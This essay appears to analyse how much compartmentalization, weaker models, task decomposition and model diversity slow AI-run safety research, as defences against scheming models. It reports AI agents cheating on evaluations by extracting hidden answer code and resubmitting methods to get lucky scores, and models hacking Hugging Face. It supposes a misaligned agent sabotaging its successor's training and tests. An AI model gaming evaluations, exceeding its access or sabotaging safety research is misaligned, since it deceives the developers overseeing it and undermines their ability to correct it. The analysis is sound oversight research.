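The loss in capability depends on which models the developer adds. The leading developers' current models are usually much closer in capability to one another than to models from a year earlier. With the success curve used earlier for a four-hour task, giving half the work to a rival's model two months behind the best would raise the expected number of attempts by about 4%, compared with about 40% for a model a year behind. Models from different companies also have different strengths, so a developer that assigns tasks well might lose nothing on some of them.

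Staff must also build and maintain tools and prompts for each model, and find out what it can be relied on to do. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, the agents differed widely in how often they delivered a usable program, from all 6 attempts with one tool to 8 of 15 with another. Of the 21 attempts that failed the entry test, 12 failed because the agent hadn't produced the required program. A developer that uses four models has to solve such problems four times instead of once, and again whenever one of the four gets an update.

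Someone then has to reconcile the models' outputs. If two models graded the same 1,000 transcripts and disagreed as often as pairs of systems did in *ClinEdge*, they would differ on about 256 of them. A person who needed ten minutes for each would spend about 43 hours reviewing them. The disagreements show the team where to look for mistakes, but reviewing them won't catch the mistakes that both models make. A developer can avoid the double grading by giving each model its own projects, but then the models no longer check each other's work.

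These costs grow with every model added, while the benefit levels off quickly. At the correlation Kohli measured, a second judge adds 0.4 of an independent vote, a third adds 0.2, and the last four of the nine judges together add about 0.2. For checking work, one or two extra models are probably enough.

A developer might hope to save money by making variants of its own model. Training several from scratch would be prohibitively expensive, so *The Case for Mixed Deployment* recommends creating differences late, for example by training copies of one base model toward different objectives or giving them different instructions. The cheapest differences seem to help the least. Nogueira and colleagues found that varying the prompt hardly made failures more independent, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that shared errors persisted when the prompt style or the random seed used in training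 changed. Different training objectives might help more, but these studies didn't test them.

### Access to competitors' models

A developer would lose the least capability by using competitors' models, but competitors have little reason to help. Developers' terms of use have commonly forbidden customers from using their systems to build competing models. Such a ban can cover safety research, because work on training a safer model is often also work on training a better one. One commenter on the essay considers a case where Anthropic trusts Google's Gemini more than its own Claude and wants Gemini to do its AI research, and calls this "almost certainly infeasible". The commenter thinks companies could more realistically let each other's models monitor research, with instructions not to help with it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already evaluated each other's models, so limited cooperation is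 possible.

Confidentiality is a problem even if the terms allow the work. To use a model on a competitor's servers, a developer has to send it information that could include details of unreleased models, training methods and unfixed weaknesses. The essay suggests that a third party could run provably secure servers for this purpose, but someone would have to build them first. The developer could also remove the sensitive parts before sending a task, but this might remove information the model needs to solve it.

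A developer that relies on a competitor's model could also lose it in the middle of a project if the competitor ends the arrangement. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it intended to cut off the coding company Cursor from its models after SpaceX bought Cursor, and proposed 12 November as the date. If a developer lost a model that had been grading transcripts, the replacement might grade more strictly or more leniently, and the team would have to regrade the old transcripts to compare them with the new ones.

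Open-weight models avoid these problems, since the developer runs its own copy, but they trail the best closed models.

### One strong model or several

Engineers may object that a group of models often does no better than its best member, and these studies largely support them. On one of Kohli's three main tasks, the nine judges together matched the best single judge, and on the other two the best judge beat the group by 6.5 and 2.5 points. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the strongest pair of models solved 97% of the problems, while the stronger model in that pair solved 98% alone. All the missile-launch programs by OpenAI's Codex that passed the entry test were free of failures, so a developer that had used only Codex would have done better than the average mixed group.

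Supporters of mixing can answer that losing a few points of accuracy is worthwhile if it helps contain a compromised model. A test score measures how well a model does the task, not whether it is compromised, and a capable schemer would presumably score well. That is a valid reason to mix models, but mixing provides containment only if the other models are sound when the best one isn't, so containment requires models that fail independently, just as accuracy does.

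How much independence a developer gains by mixing models probably depends on where the flaw came from. If one model developed it by accident in training, as seems likely for Astra's poor work on safety research, a mixture should contain it well, even if all the models come from one company. If scheming results from something all developers do, such as rewarding models for results without seeing how they got them, a rival's model may scheme too. Nobody knows which is more likely.

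Developers can get much of the protection of using different models without dividing the work evenly among them. They can give the main work to the model they trust most and have one or two different models check the parts where sabotage would do the most harm, such as the code that loads training data or computes scores. The best model still does most of the research, so little capability is lost. If the main model is honest, a bad checker can do little harm beyond raising false alarms, and if the main model isn't honest, an honest checker has a chance of catching it. But the checkers have to read the laboratory's most sensitive code, so a developer that doesn't want competitors to see that code would have to use open-weight models or its own.

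## How slower tasks add up to a later result

When a developer uses weaker models, divided tasks and outside checkers, each restriction slows only some stages of a project. A stage that takes little of the project's time adds little to the total delay, even if it becomes much slower, so the developer can't find the total by adding up the separate slowdowns.

### Adding up the stages

Suppose a safety project takes three months, with 50% of that time spent on experiments on the company's chips, 30% on work by AI agents and 20% on human review. (All figures in this example are invented.) Compartmentalization doubles the time the agents need and lengthens the review by half, because people now have to read what passes between steps. The experiments take as long as before. The three stages now take 50%, 60% and 30% of the original total, or 140% together, so the slowdown factor is 1.4 and the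 project takes 4.2 months. Adding the two increases without weighting them by each stage's share of the time would give a factor of 2.5, which is too high.

The general rule is

slowdown factor = sum over stages of (share of the original time × slowdown of that stage)

Computer scientists call this reasoning Amdahl's law, which *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies to work done by AI agents. If a share *s* of a job runs *N* times as fast and the rest is unchanged, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*N*). Compartmentalization slows that share, so *N* is less than 1. With *s* = 0.3 and *N* = 0.5, the project runs at 77% of its former speed and takes 1.3 times as long. The slower review adds the remaining 0.1.

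Within a single stage, slowdowns multiply if they are independent. If a weaker model needs 1.5 times as many attempts, waiting for permissions adds 20% to the time for each attempt, and poor notes between steps add another 10%, the agents' work takes 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.1, or about twice as long. But the slowdowns often depend on each other. A weak model falls behind much less on short tasks than on long ones, so cutting the work into short steps reduces the slowdown from using one. Short steps could also increase that slowdown if the weak model writes worse notes for the next step.

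The same two restrictions cause very different delays when the shares change.

| Kind of project | Experiments | Agent work | Human review | Slowdown factor | Three months become |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly large training runs | 80% | 12% | 8% | 1.16 | 3.5 months |
| The example above | 50% | 30% | 20% | 1.40 | 4.2 months |
| Mostly human judgement | 20% | 20% | 60% | 1.50 | 4.5 months |
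| Mostly writing and analysis by agents | 10% | 60% | 30% | 1.75 | 5.3 months |

### When scarce chips hide the cost

Slower agents hardly delay a project that spends most of its time waiting for experiments. For example, if an agent takes two days instead of one to prepare a three-week training run, the result arrives one day later. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the long wait to learn whether an algorithmic change improved a model as one of the practical obstacles to faster AI research.

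A laboratory that runs many projects at once loses less output to compartments, because its agents can work on one project while another uses the chips. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, an Apollo Research report by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), points out that AI research can run only as fast as its slowest stage. In the three-month example, each project needs the chips for 1.5 months, the agents for 0.9 and the reviewers for 0.6, so if the stages of different projects overlap perfectly, the laboratory finishes a project every 1.5 months. With compartments, the agents need 1.8 months per project and become the slowest stage, so the laboratory finishes a project every 1.8 months. That interval is only 1.2 times as long, and the laboratory could remove the difference by running more agents. But each project still takes 4.2 months from start to finish. A developer that needs one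 particular safety result before it releases a model gets that result 1.2 months late, however quickly the laboratory finishes its other projects.

Whether slower tasks delay a result depends partly on whether labour and computing power can replace each other. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, treat human labour, chips for experiments and chips for running AI models as separate inputs to research. If the inputs are strong complements, so that more of one can't make up for too little of another, the scarcest input limits how fast research goes. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an argument by Whitfill and Wu that computing power and thinking are complements in frontier experiments. If they are right, a laboratory short of chips could waste a good deal of agent labour before its results were delayed. If instead clever agents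 can replace a large experiment with a small one, slowing them down delays the research even where chips are scarce.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited Astra to more secure research environments. OpenAI reported that in the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. By these figures, Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the workloads OpenAI analyzed, and the total fell by only about 2%.

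This shows that restrictions on one model needn't leave chips idle, but research may still have slowed, since OpenAI measured how chips were allocated, not what the research produced. Work that requires the restricted model also can't move to another one. For example, experiments on a different model are at best a partial substitute for studying Astra when researchers want to know why it underperforms on safety research.

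Scarce chips can also make compartmentalization slow a project further. If one run in three is a repeat because the agents are isolated, the team needs 50% more runs. In the three-month example, the experiments then grow from 50% to 75% of the original project time, and the slowdown factor rises from 1.4 to 1.65. Adding agents to make up for the slower work takes chips away from experiments. Suppose no runs are repeated, but agents use a fifth of the laboratory's chips and the developer doubles their number. The experiments' share of the chips falls from four fifths to three fifths, so they take a third longer. The agents' stage returns to its original length, but the project still takes about 1.27 times as long.

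Slower agents probably delay safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research spends less time waiting for chips, when slower agents would cause no extra delay. In their essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt and Stastny expect additional thinking, relative to additional computing power, to benefit work on making AIs trustworthy more than capabilities work. A conceptual argument needs hardly any chips, so if the agents working on it slow down, the result is delayed by the full amount.

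### Waiting for people

Human attention is often scarcer than agent labour. Pistillo and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. On that figure, a ten-hour session contains two hours of work and eight of waiting. If a restriction doubles the work, the session takes 12 hours. If it instead adds half to the waiting, the session takes 14. (An idle session doesn't always hold up a project, since the person may be busy with something more urgent.)

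A developer should therefore worry more about restrictions that require human approval than about those that only make the agents less efficient. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. According to Pistillo and colleagues, the company's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. At ten minutes each, reading every flagged transcript would take more than 400 full-time staff. At this volume, a developer could not require a person to read everything that passes between agents. It would have to choose the few most important interfaces for people to check and let software check the others.

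The developer also can't always make up the lost time by adding agents. *The Novelty Bottleneck* compares this with Brooks's law, the observation that adding people to a late software project increases the effort they spend on communicating. Isolation would reduce that effort, because fewer agents talk to each other. But the paper's main point is that extra agents don't help with a new kind of problem if progress depends on one person's thinking. They are more useful for doing more routine work in the same time. A laboratory with slow but plentiful agents could grade more transcripts by the end of the month without working out any sooner what the grades mean.

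OpenAI's agents still depend on people. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully in the six months before September 2026 involved at least one human intervention. In a compartmentalized project, the person who intervenes also has to know what the agent is allowed to see, and may first have to find out what another agent did.

As agents get faster, more of the delay comes from the human steps. Suppose the agents in the three-month example become ten times as fast, so that their work takes 3% of the original time instead of 30%. Without restrictions, the project now takes 73% of the original three months. With them, it takes 86%, or about 1.18 times as long. Most of that delay comes from the review, and very little from the slower agents. A rival that also lets AIs do the reviewing would finish in 53% of the original time, so the restricted developer would take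 1.62 times as long as that rival. Pistillo and colleagues argue that this is true of automation generally, and that as companies automate the rest of the process, each remaining human step slows them down more.

The delay can also grow from one generation of models to the next if the developer restricts its capabilities research too. Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index has recently made AI research about 9% more productive. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, a developer whose models arrive 1.2 months late would be 1.4 points behind where it would have been, and its research would be about 11% less productive in the meantime. They calculate that each point would have to raise productivity by 15% for progress to accelerate without any growth in outside inputs such as people and chips. Their estimate is below that, so for now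 a single delay probably wouldn't grow without limit, though the estimate is uncertain and they think the effect has been getting stronger.

### When compartments save time

Compartmentalization can also save time, because a developer has less work to redo if it stops trusting a model. Let *c* be the time compartmentalization adds, as a share of the project's length without it, so a slowdown factor of 1.4 means *c* = 0.4. Let *p* be the chance that the developer later stops trusting the model, *L* the share of the work it must then redo without compartments, and *l* the share with them.

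Without compartments, the project takes 1 unit of time, and with probability *p* the developer spends another *L* redoing work. The expected time is 1 + *p* × *L*. With compartments, both the first attempt and the rework are slower, so the expected time is (1 + *c*)(1 + *p* × *l*). Compartments save time on average if

(1 + *c*)(1 + *p* × *l*) < 1 + *p* × *L*

which is the same as

*c* < *p*(*L* − *l*) / (1 + *p* × *l*)

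Suppose there is a 20% chance that the model turns out to be untrustworthy, in which case the developer would have to redo 90% of the work if it had not used compartments, or 30% if it had. The expected times are 1.18 without compartments and 1.06 × (1 + *c*) with them, so compartments save time only if *c* is below about 11%. The table gives the limit on *c* for other probabilities, with the same shares of rework.

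| Chance of later distrust, *p* | Largest added time that pays for itself |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 100% | 46% |

The slowdown factor of 1.4 from the stage-by-stage example is far above the limit. For it to be worthwhile at these shares, the developer would need to be about 83% sure that it would later distrust the model, and a developer that sure shouldn't use the model at all. Whatever the shares, the added time is never worthwhile if it exceeds *p* × *L*, because that is the most rework it could avoid.

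The formula also uses the same *p* with and without compartments. This makes sense if the developer limits one suspect model to part of the work and gives the rest to models it trusts more. If it instead divides the work among several equally suspect models, the expected rework can increase, as it did in the invented ten-week project at the start. When that happens, the project takes longer on average, even if dividing the work takes no extra time.

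But averages are a poor guide for a developer with a deadline. Take a twelve-month programme with the same chances and an added time of 25%, which is more than twice the break-even. Without compartments, it takes 12 months if the model turns out to be sound and 22.8 if it doesn't, for an average of 14.2. With compartments, it takes 15 and 19.5 months respectively, for an average of 15.9. If the deadline is 20 months, the compartmentalized programme always meets it, whereas the other misses it one time in five. If the deadline is 14 months, the compartmentalized programme never meets it. The slower programme therefore suits a developer whose deadline is far enough away to absorb the slowdown, because its worst case is shorter.

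The rework may also extend beyond the project itself. Suppose two later projects of the same size build on the first. Without compartments, distrusting the model would then mean redoing 2.7 projects' worth of work instead of 0.9. If compartments still confine the loss to 30% of the first project, the limit on *c* rises from 11% to about 45%, and a factor of 1.4 becomes worthwhile. This case is optimistic because it requires later projects to depend only on the parts that survived. Early work that everything else relies on, such as the code that computes scores, is still the best candidate for burdensome restrictions.

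These calculations count only corruption that somebody discovers. If nobody notices it, there is no rework to avoid, and compartments only add delay. A slowdown far above the break-even must therefore be justified by the harm that compartments prevent when people would otherwise believe a false result. In the twelve-month programme, the restrictions add about 1.7 months to the expected time. Suppose they also lower the chance that a dangerously misaligned model gets released because of sabotaged research from 5% to 2.5%. The delay is then worthwhile if the developer would wait 70 months, or nearly six years, to prevent such a release for certain. That wait seems reasonable if the release could be catastrophic, but excessive if it would only embarrass the company.

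Undetected corruption is a realistic worry, because auditors did badly at recognising sabotaged research. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the harm could compound. A misaligned agent could influence the training of its more capable successor and sabotage the tests that might reveal the problem, and the successor could then do the same to the next model. The amount of rework doesn't capture this harm. On the other hand, the comparison leaves out whatever goes wrong during the extra months, such as a less careful competitor finishing first.

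### The price in lead time

Greenblatt and Stastny use "deference-goodness" for how aligned and effective AIs are at the tasks people would hand over to them, beyond what general capability alone would bring. The "deference-goodness tax" is the research effort needed to keep this quality high enough at a given level of capability, as a percentage of the effort needed to reach that level. They measure effort in computing power, both for experiments and for running the AIs. With a tax of 50%, a developer needs one unit of computing power to keep its AIs trustworthy for every two it uses to make them more capable. Greenblatt and Stastny think the tax could be negligible if people find good solutions beforehand, or as high as ten times the effort that goes into capability.

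Greenblatt and Stastny then express the total as lead time, because safety work delays a developer with a fixed supply of chips. If the next level of capability takes two months and the tax is 50%, the safety work adds one month. A competitor that works at the same speed and skips the safety work will catch up unless it started at least a month behind. Their example of a total for the whole period in which AIs rapidly improve AI software is three months. If compartmentalization slows the safety work by a factor of 1.4, that becomes 4.2 months. They recognise this kind of slowdown themselves, noting that if the AIs are reliable only when many different AIs check each other's work, the delay has the same effect as starting with slower AIs.

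Greenblatt and Stastny think that if people have prepared the first trusted AIs well, the AIs would probably manage the risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month. They put the chance at ">90%?", and the question mark is theirs. They are optimistic partly because the AIs could gain more time, for example by negotiating with competitors, and partly because the tax should fall as AI labour becomes plentiful. But their guess assumes that the AIs aren't scheming, and it leaves out the months people need beforehand. A developer with a five-month lead that needed three months of preparation and one month afterwards would finish with a month to spare. If compartments stretched the preparation to 4.2 months, the developer would need 5.2 months in total, which is longer than its lead.

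The alignment roadmap that accompanies *AI 2040*, a set of plans for the arrival of very capable AI, roughly estimates how far safety research would lag behind AI research. It assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months, much less time than the main plan allows. One calculation estimates the speed-up of safety research labour by raising the speed-up of AI research labour to the power of 0.6. If AIs make AI research labour 3 times as fast, safety research labour becomes about 1.9 times as fast. At 15 times, it becomes about 5 times as fast. The exponent is a guess, based on the view that safety research is more confused and its results harder to check.

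On this guess, capabilities research that would have taken 15 months of human labour takes one month, and safety research that would have taken just as long takes about three. Slowing only the safety research by a factor of 1.4 lengthens it to 4.1 months. This may count some of the slowdown twice because, according to the roadmap, the restrictions needed to control AIs will hold safety research back even further as the AIs improve.

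How much slower tasks matter depends on how much work there is compared with the time available. In one summary of Greenblatt and Stastny's argument, a reckless competitor is supposed to be three months from runaway software progress, and dealing with this safely would take people 25 to 125 years of research, or 100 to 500 times as long. The summary's author guesses that AIs whose work people check could speed up this research perhaps tenfold, but that unchecked AIs might speed it up 500 times, because they think faster and there are more of them. If so, only deferring to the AIs would be fast enough. But the author admits that the ratio of 100 to 500 is an assumption with nothing behind it, and that the true ratio may be only 10.

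The next table applies the slowdown factor of 1.4 to these guesses, for a developer with three months.

| Workload relative to lead time | Checked AIs (10 times human speed) | Checked, with compartments | Unchecked AIs (500 times) | Unchecked, with compartments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3 months | 4.2 months | 2 days | 3 days |
| 100 times | 2.5 years | 3.5 years | 18 days | 26 days |
| 500 times | 12.5 years | 17.5 years | 3 months | 4.2 months |

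At 10 times, checked AIs finish exactly on time, and compartments make them more than a month late. The developer could then keep people in charge if it restricted only the most sensitive work or found an extra five weeks. At 100 times, the factor of 1.4 doesn't affect whether the AIs finish on time, because checked AIs are years too slow even without compartments and unchecked AIs finish in time even with them. At 500 times, even unchecked AIs have no time to spare, so compartments would make them late.

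The columns for unchecked AIs assume that software enforces the compartments without human help. If people still had to do 1% of the work at human speed, then by Amdahl's law, AIs that did the rest 500 times as fast would speed up the whole by only about 83 times. The 100-times workload would then take 3.6 months instead of 18 days, and the developer would miss its deadline.

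## How the cost could be measured

These calculations use an invented slowdown factor of 1.4, and apparently nobody has published a measured one for compartmentalized research. A laboratory that already uses AI agents for research could measure the slowdown by giving groups of agents the same problems with and without the restrictions.

### An experiment with sixteen arms

Every group of agents gets the same research problem, computing budget and deadline. The laboratory switches each of the four restrictions on or off, which gives 16 combinations, or arms, from no restrictions to all four.

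| Restriction | Off | On |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models | Agents run the developer's best model | Agents run a model from a year earlier |
| Decomposition | Agents divide the work however they like | Separate agents choose the method, write the code and interpret the results, and each sees only the previous one's output |
| Isolation | Agents read one another's results and know what the work is for | Agents do neither |
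| Model diversity | All agents run the same model | Agents run models from several developers |

When the decomposition restriction is off, agents may still divide the work wherever that helps. The computing budget has to cover whatever a restriction uses, such as repeated instructions or a second grader. Staff time also needs a common limit across arms, or one arm could look fast only because staff spent all day approving its requests. Testing model diversity requires extra runs in which each of the other models works alone, to help tell whether a poor result comes from mixing models or from including a worse one.

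Testing the restrictions one at a time would take fewer arms but could get the combined slowdown wrong. Suppose, to use invented figures, that weaker models alone slow the research by a factor of 1.3 and decomposition alone by 1.4. Multiplying them gives 1.82, but the arm with both might take only 1.5 times as long, because weak models do relatively well on short steps. Isolation and diversity could interact the other way. If a mixed team does well because one model builds on another's discoveries, isolating the agents removes that advantage.

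Running all the arms is also efficient, because every run provides evidence about all four restrictions. A laboratory that can't afford 16 arms could choose eight, with each restriction applied in four of them. It could still estimate the average effect of each restriction, but it couldn't fully separate the interactions. For example, it might not be able to distinguish an interaction between weaker models and decomposition from one between isolation and diversity.

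### Time to a result and quality at a deadline

The laboratory should record each group's best score hour by hour, because a single figure can hide a large loss. In an invented example, unrestricted agents score 0.60 after 20 hours and only 0.62 by the 48-hour deadline, while restricted agents need all 48 hours to reach 0.60. The restrictions lower the final score by only 0.02, but the slowdown factor for reaching 0.60 is 2.4.

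Measuring only the time taken to reach a target can also mislead. Restricted agents might reach 0.50 as quickly as unrestricted ones and then improve no further. If the laboratory had chosen 0.50 as its target, it would find no slowdown.

Some runs will not reach the target by the deadline. The laboratory should count them as taking longer than the deadline and report how many there were. Letting a few continue well past the deadline would help show whether the restrictions delayed the result or prevented it.

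For quality at the deadline, a convenient measure is the retained gain:

retained gain = (restricted score − baseline) / (unrestricted score − baseline)

In Anthropic's weak-to-strong study, human researchers scored 0.23 and unrestricted agents scored 0.97, a gain of 0.74. If restricted agents scored a hypothetical 0.60, their gain would be 0.37, so they would retain half of the unrestricted agents' gain. A retained fraction of 1 means that the restrictions did not lower the score, and a negative fraction means that the restricted agents did worse than the human researchers.

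The result depends on the baseline. If the baseline were 0 instead of the human score, the same 0.60 would count as 62% retained. The measure is also unreliable when unrestricted agents barely beat the baseline. If they beat it by 0.02, an error of 0.01 in the restricted score changes the retained share by 50 percentage points. Retaining half the gain also doesn't mean the work takes twice as long, since later improvements are often harder to find than early ones.

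### A ready test bed

An Anthropic study from August 2026 already has most of what this experiment needs. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten alignment failures in small open-weight models. The failures included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. For each attempt, an agent devised a training method, trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score.

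Each method was scored on the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. Chen and colleagues used three to five benchmarks for each failure and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left any benchmark unimproved scored zero. A separate check disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. A laboratory that compares arms should also publish the results for each benchmark, because a restriction that prevents a small gain on the hardest benchmark could reduce the whole score to zero.

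Each of the ten failures had one further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the leading method beat the untrained model on all ten. Such tests are necessary because agents can improve a score without fixing the problem. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark. It closed 2.0% on a second benchmark and widened the distance by 11.9% on a third.

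For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

The human proposals could still serve as fixed benchmarks for timing the agents. For four of the failures, at least one human proposal passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The agents overtook the best of these proposals after 8.6 hours on average. If restricted agents took 12.9 hours, the slowdown factor would be 1.5.

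Human guidance made little difference. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well. On one failure, they also gave each of five agents a different human idea. These teams explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods and their final results were no better. The laboratory can therefore simplify the experiment by leaving human ideas out of every arm, without handicapping the agents.

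### The arms that are missing

Chen and colleagues had the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 retrain an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the retrained model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. No stronger model tried the same task, so this doesn't show how much using the weaker one slowed the work or worsened the result. The researchers also didn't run matched comparisons with weaker models, with a mixture of models, or with the steps of each attempt divided among separate agents.

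The study comes closest to testing isolation. On the problem of models agreeing with users' false beliefs, the best method closed 23.3% of the distance when the five agents shared a forum and a leaderboard, and 17.1% when they couldn't see one another's results. Measured from the untrained model, the isolated agents achieved 73% of the gain that the sharing agents did.

This figure is very uncertain because each condition had only one run. In another condition, the agents lost internet access but kept a saved review of the literature, and their score rose to 29.4%. Losing the internet probably didn't help that much, so chance may explain a difference as large as the forum's apparent effect. Chen and colleagues confirm that repeated runs of one condition differed by more than the gaps between conditions.

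A laboratory could overcome this with more runs. If it ran each of the 16 arms once on each of the ten failures, it would have 160 runs, with each restriction on in 80 and off in 80. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the laboratory could estimate the average effect of each restriction to within about 3 points, and the interaction between any two to within about 6. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at roughly $4 an hour, so a large developer could easily afford 160 runs with five agents each for 48 hours, which would cost about $154,000 plus the chips and the monitoring.

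### Cheating and lucky scores

Cheating by unrestricted agents can make the restrictions seem to reduce performance more than they do. If unrestricted agents find a hidden answer key that isolated agents can't reach, the isolated agents will score lower without having done worse research. Suppose the unrestricted agents would have scored 0.87 instead of 0.97 if they had worked honestly. The isolated agents' score of 0.60 would then represent a retained gain of 58% instead of 50%.

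How evaluators treat cheating can greatly change a result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's 50% time horizon depends on how it treats these attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
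|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. A laboratory should likewise report its results under all three treatments. If the effect of the restrictions differs greatly between treatments, the results reflect opportunities to cheat as well as research ability.

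In the Anthropic study, monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), which Chen and colleagues excluded. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance. But the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined agent might have manipulated the scoring.

Even an honest agent's best score is usually too high, because the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. Arms that make more attempts benefit slightly more. If all methods were equally good and the scores had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best of 150 scores would be about 8 points too high and the best of 50 about 7. The laboratory can avoid this bias by testing each arm's chosen method again on new questions.

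The choice of test can matter more than luck. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, using new conversations invented by another model. For hidden instructions, the middle-ranked method gained 6.2 points and the best method gained 6.6. A restricted team that found only the middle-ranked method would seem far behind on the benchmarks but would keep 94% of the best method's gain in the audit.

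### Research without an automatic score

All ten alignment failures have benchmarks, but much alignment research doesn't. Chen and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to open-ended work that people find hard to supervise. The test bed may also understate how much decomposition and isolation hinder research. An agent that gets a score every half hour can learn from it even if it knows little about the other agents' work, but an agent that lacks context in conceptual research has no such score to correct it.

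Experts could grade open-ended work instead. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate funds for experiments. Those researchers then graded the agents' papers.

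The agents ran the experiments and produced complete papers, but the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6. The agents dismissed promising ideas after small tests and drew conclusions that didn't follow from their evidence. One AI reviewing tool still recommended accepting early drafts. A laboratory that relied on that tool, or counted finished papers, would have recorded a success.

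The agents ran Opus 4.8, the same model that had beaten the human proposals on Anthropic's benchmarks. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same problems. The study covered only two research questions, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the graders knew an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. That bias would matter less in a comparison of restricted and unrestricted agents, because the graders needn't be told which agents wrote which paper.

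A harder problem is that unrestricted agents did so badly that restrictions could hardly have lowered their grades. Finding no difference would therefore reveal little about how much they hinder research. For now, a laboratory would have to measure the effect of restrictions on open-ended research by randomly assigning human-led teams to work with restricted or unrestricted agents. It would need many teams because their abilities differ.

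The agents also managed their time poorly, which makes speed harder to measure. One of the two agents running Opus 4.8 declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, and both left more than half of their model budget unspent. GPT-5.6 Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. Independent graders should therefore decide when a result is good enough, and the laboratory should report whether each agent stopped because it ran out of time, money or things to try.

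### Measuring restrictions in ordinary work

An experiment on selected problems leaves out much of a real laboratory, including meetings, urgent requests and undocumented code. The developer could also measure the restrictions' effects on its teams' regular work. If it already plans to compartmentalize all its safety teams, it can introduce the rules to one team at a time in random order. The teams still waiting then show what would have happened without the rules.

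Suppose, again with invented figures, that a restricted team goes from ten useful results a month to eight, while the waiting teams go from ten to twelve because a better model has arrived. Comparing the restricted team only with its own earlier output gives a slowdown factor of 10/8, or 1.25. But without the rules it would probably have reached twelve as well, so the factor is closer to 12/8, or 1.5.

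The comparison works only if the teams don't affect each other much. If the waiting teams speed up by taking over chips that the restricted team no longer uses, the estimated loss from the restrictions will be too high. It will be too low if the restricted team relies on results from the waiting teams, and the full loss will appear only after every team has adopted the restrictions. The first weeks may also be unusually slow while people learn the rules.

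The developer also has to choose what counts as a useful result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers as they adopted successive AI coding tools. Together, the tools increased commits (saved changes to code) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the total use of new apps didn't increase. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to stages of software production that still depend on people.

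If losses followed the same pattern as these gains, taking all the tools away would reduce commits by 64% but releases by 23%. A laboratory that counted commits would then greatly overstate the harm from restrictions. It should instead count results that other researchers use, although these take longer to appear. Demirer and colleagues also offer checks for studies that can't assign tools at random. They matched each developer with someone who had been similarly active a year earlier, confirmed that the two groups followed similar trends before adoption, and applied the same method to tools without AI.

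Simple before-and-after comparisons are risky because people can change how they work in response to a rule. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its staff to double their output with AI. It found that the share of code submissions reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The company kept up partly by letting more code skip human review. Staff under compartmentalization rules might similarly approve requests without reading them. The measured delay would then be small, but the rules would provide little protection, so the laboratory should track how carefully people check requests as well as how long the checks take.

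A developer could also estimate the cost by comparing research results from the weeks before, during and after a sudden pause. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after it discovered that its models had hacked Hugging Face. The comparison would be imprecise, because the incident behind a pause also takes up staff time and projects already under way may keep producing results for weeks. If some teams lose access to a model while others keep it, comparing those teams is more informative than comparing the whole company with its own past.

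### What companies already report

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so the evidence has to come from inside companies. In September 2026, the company reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Raj's *AI is now building AI* explains that "leads" means Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

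IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic calculated this share by sampling about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how much of each kind of task AI performed, and separate Claude models rated the degree of automation. If Claude were compromised, both the research and these ratings would be in doubt.

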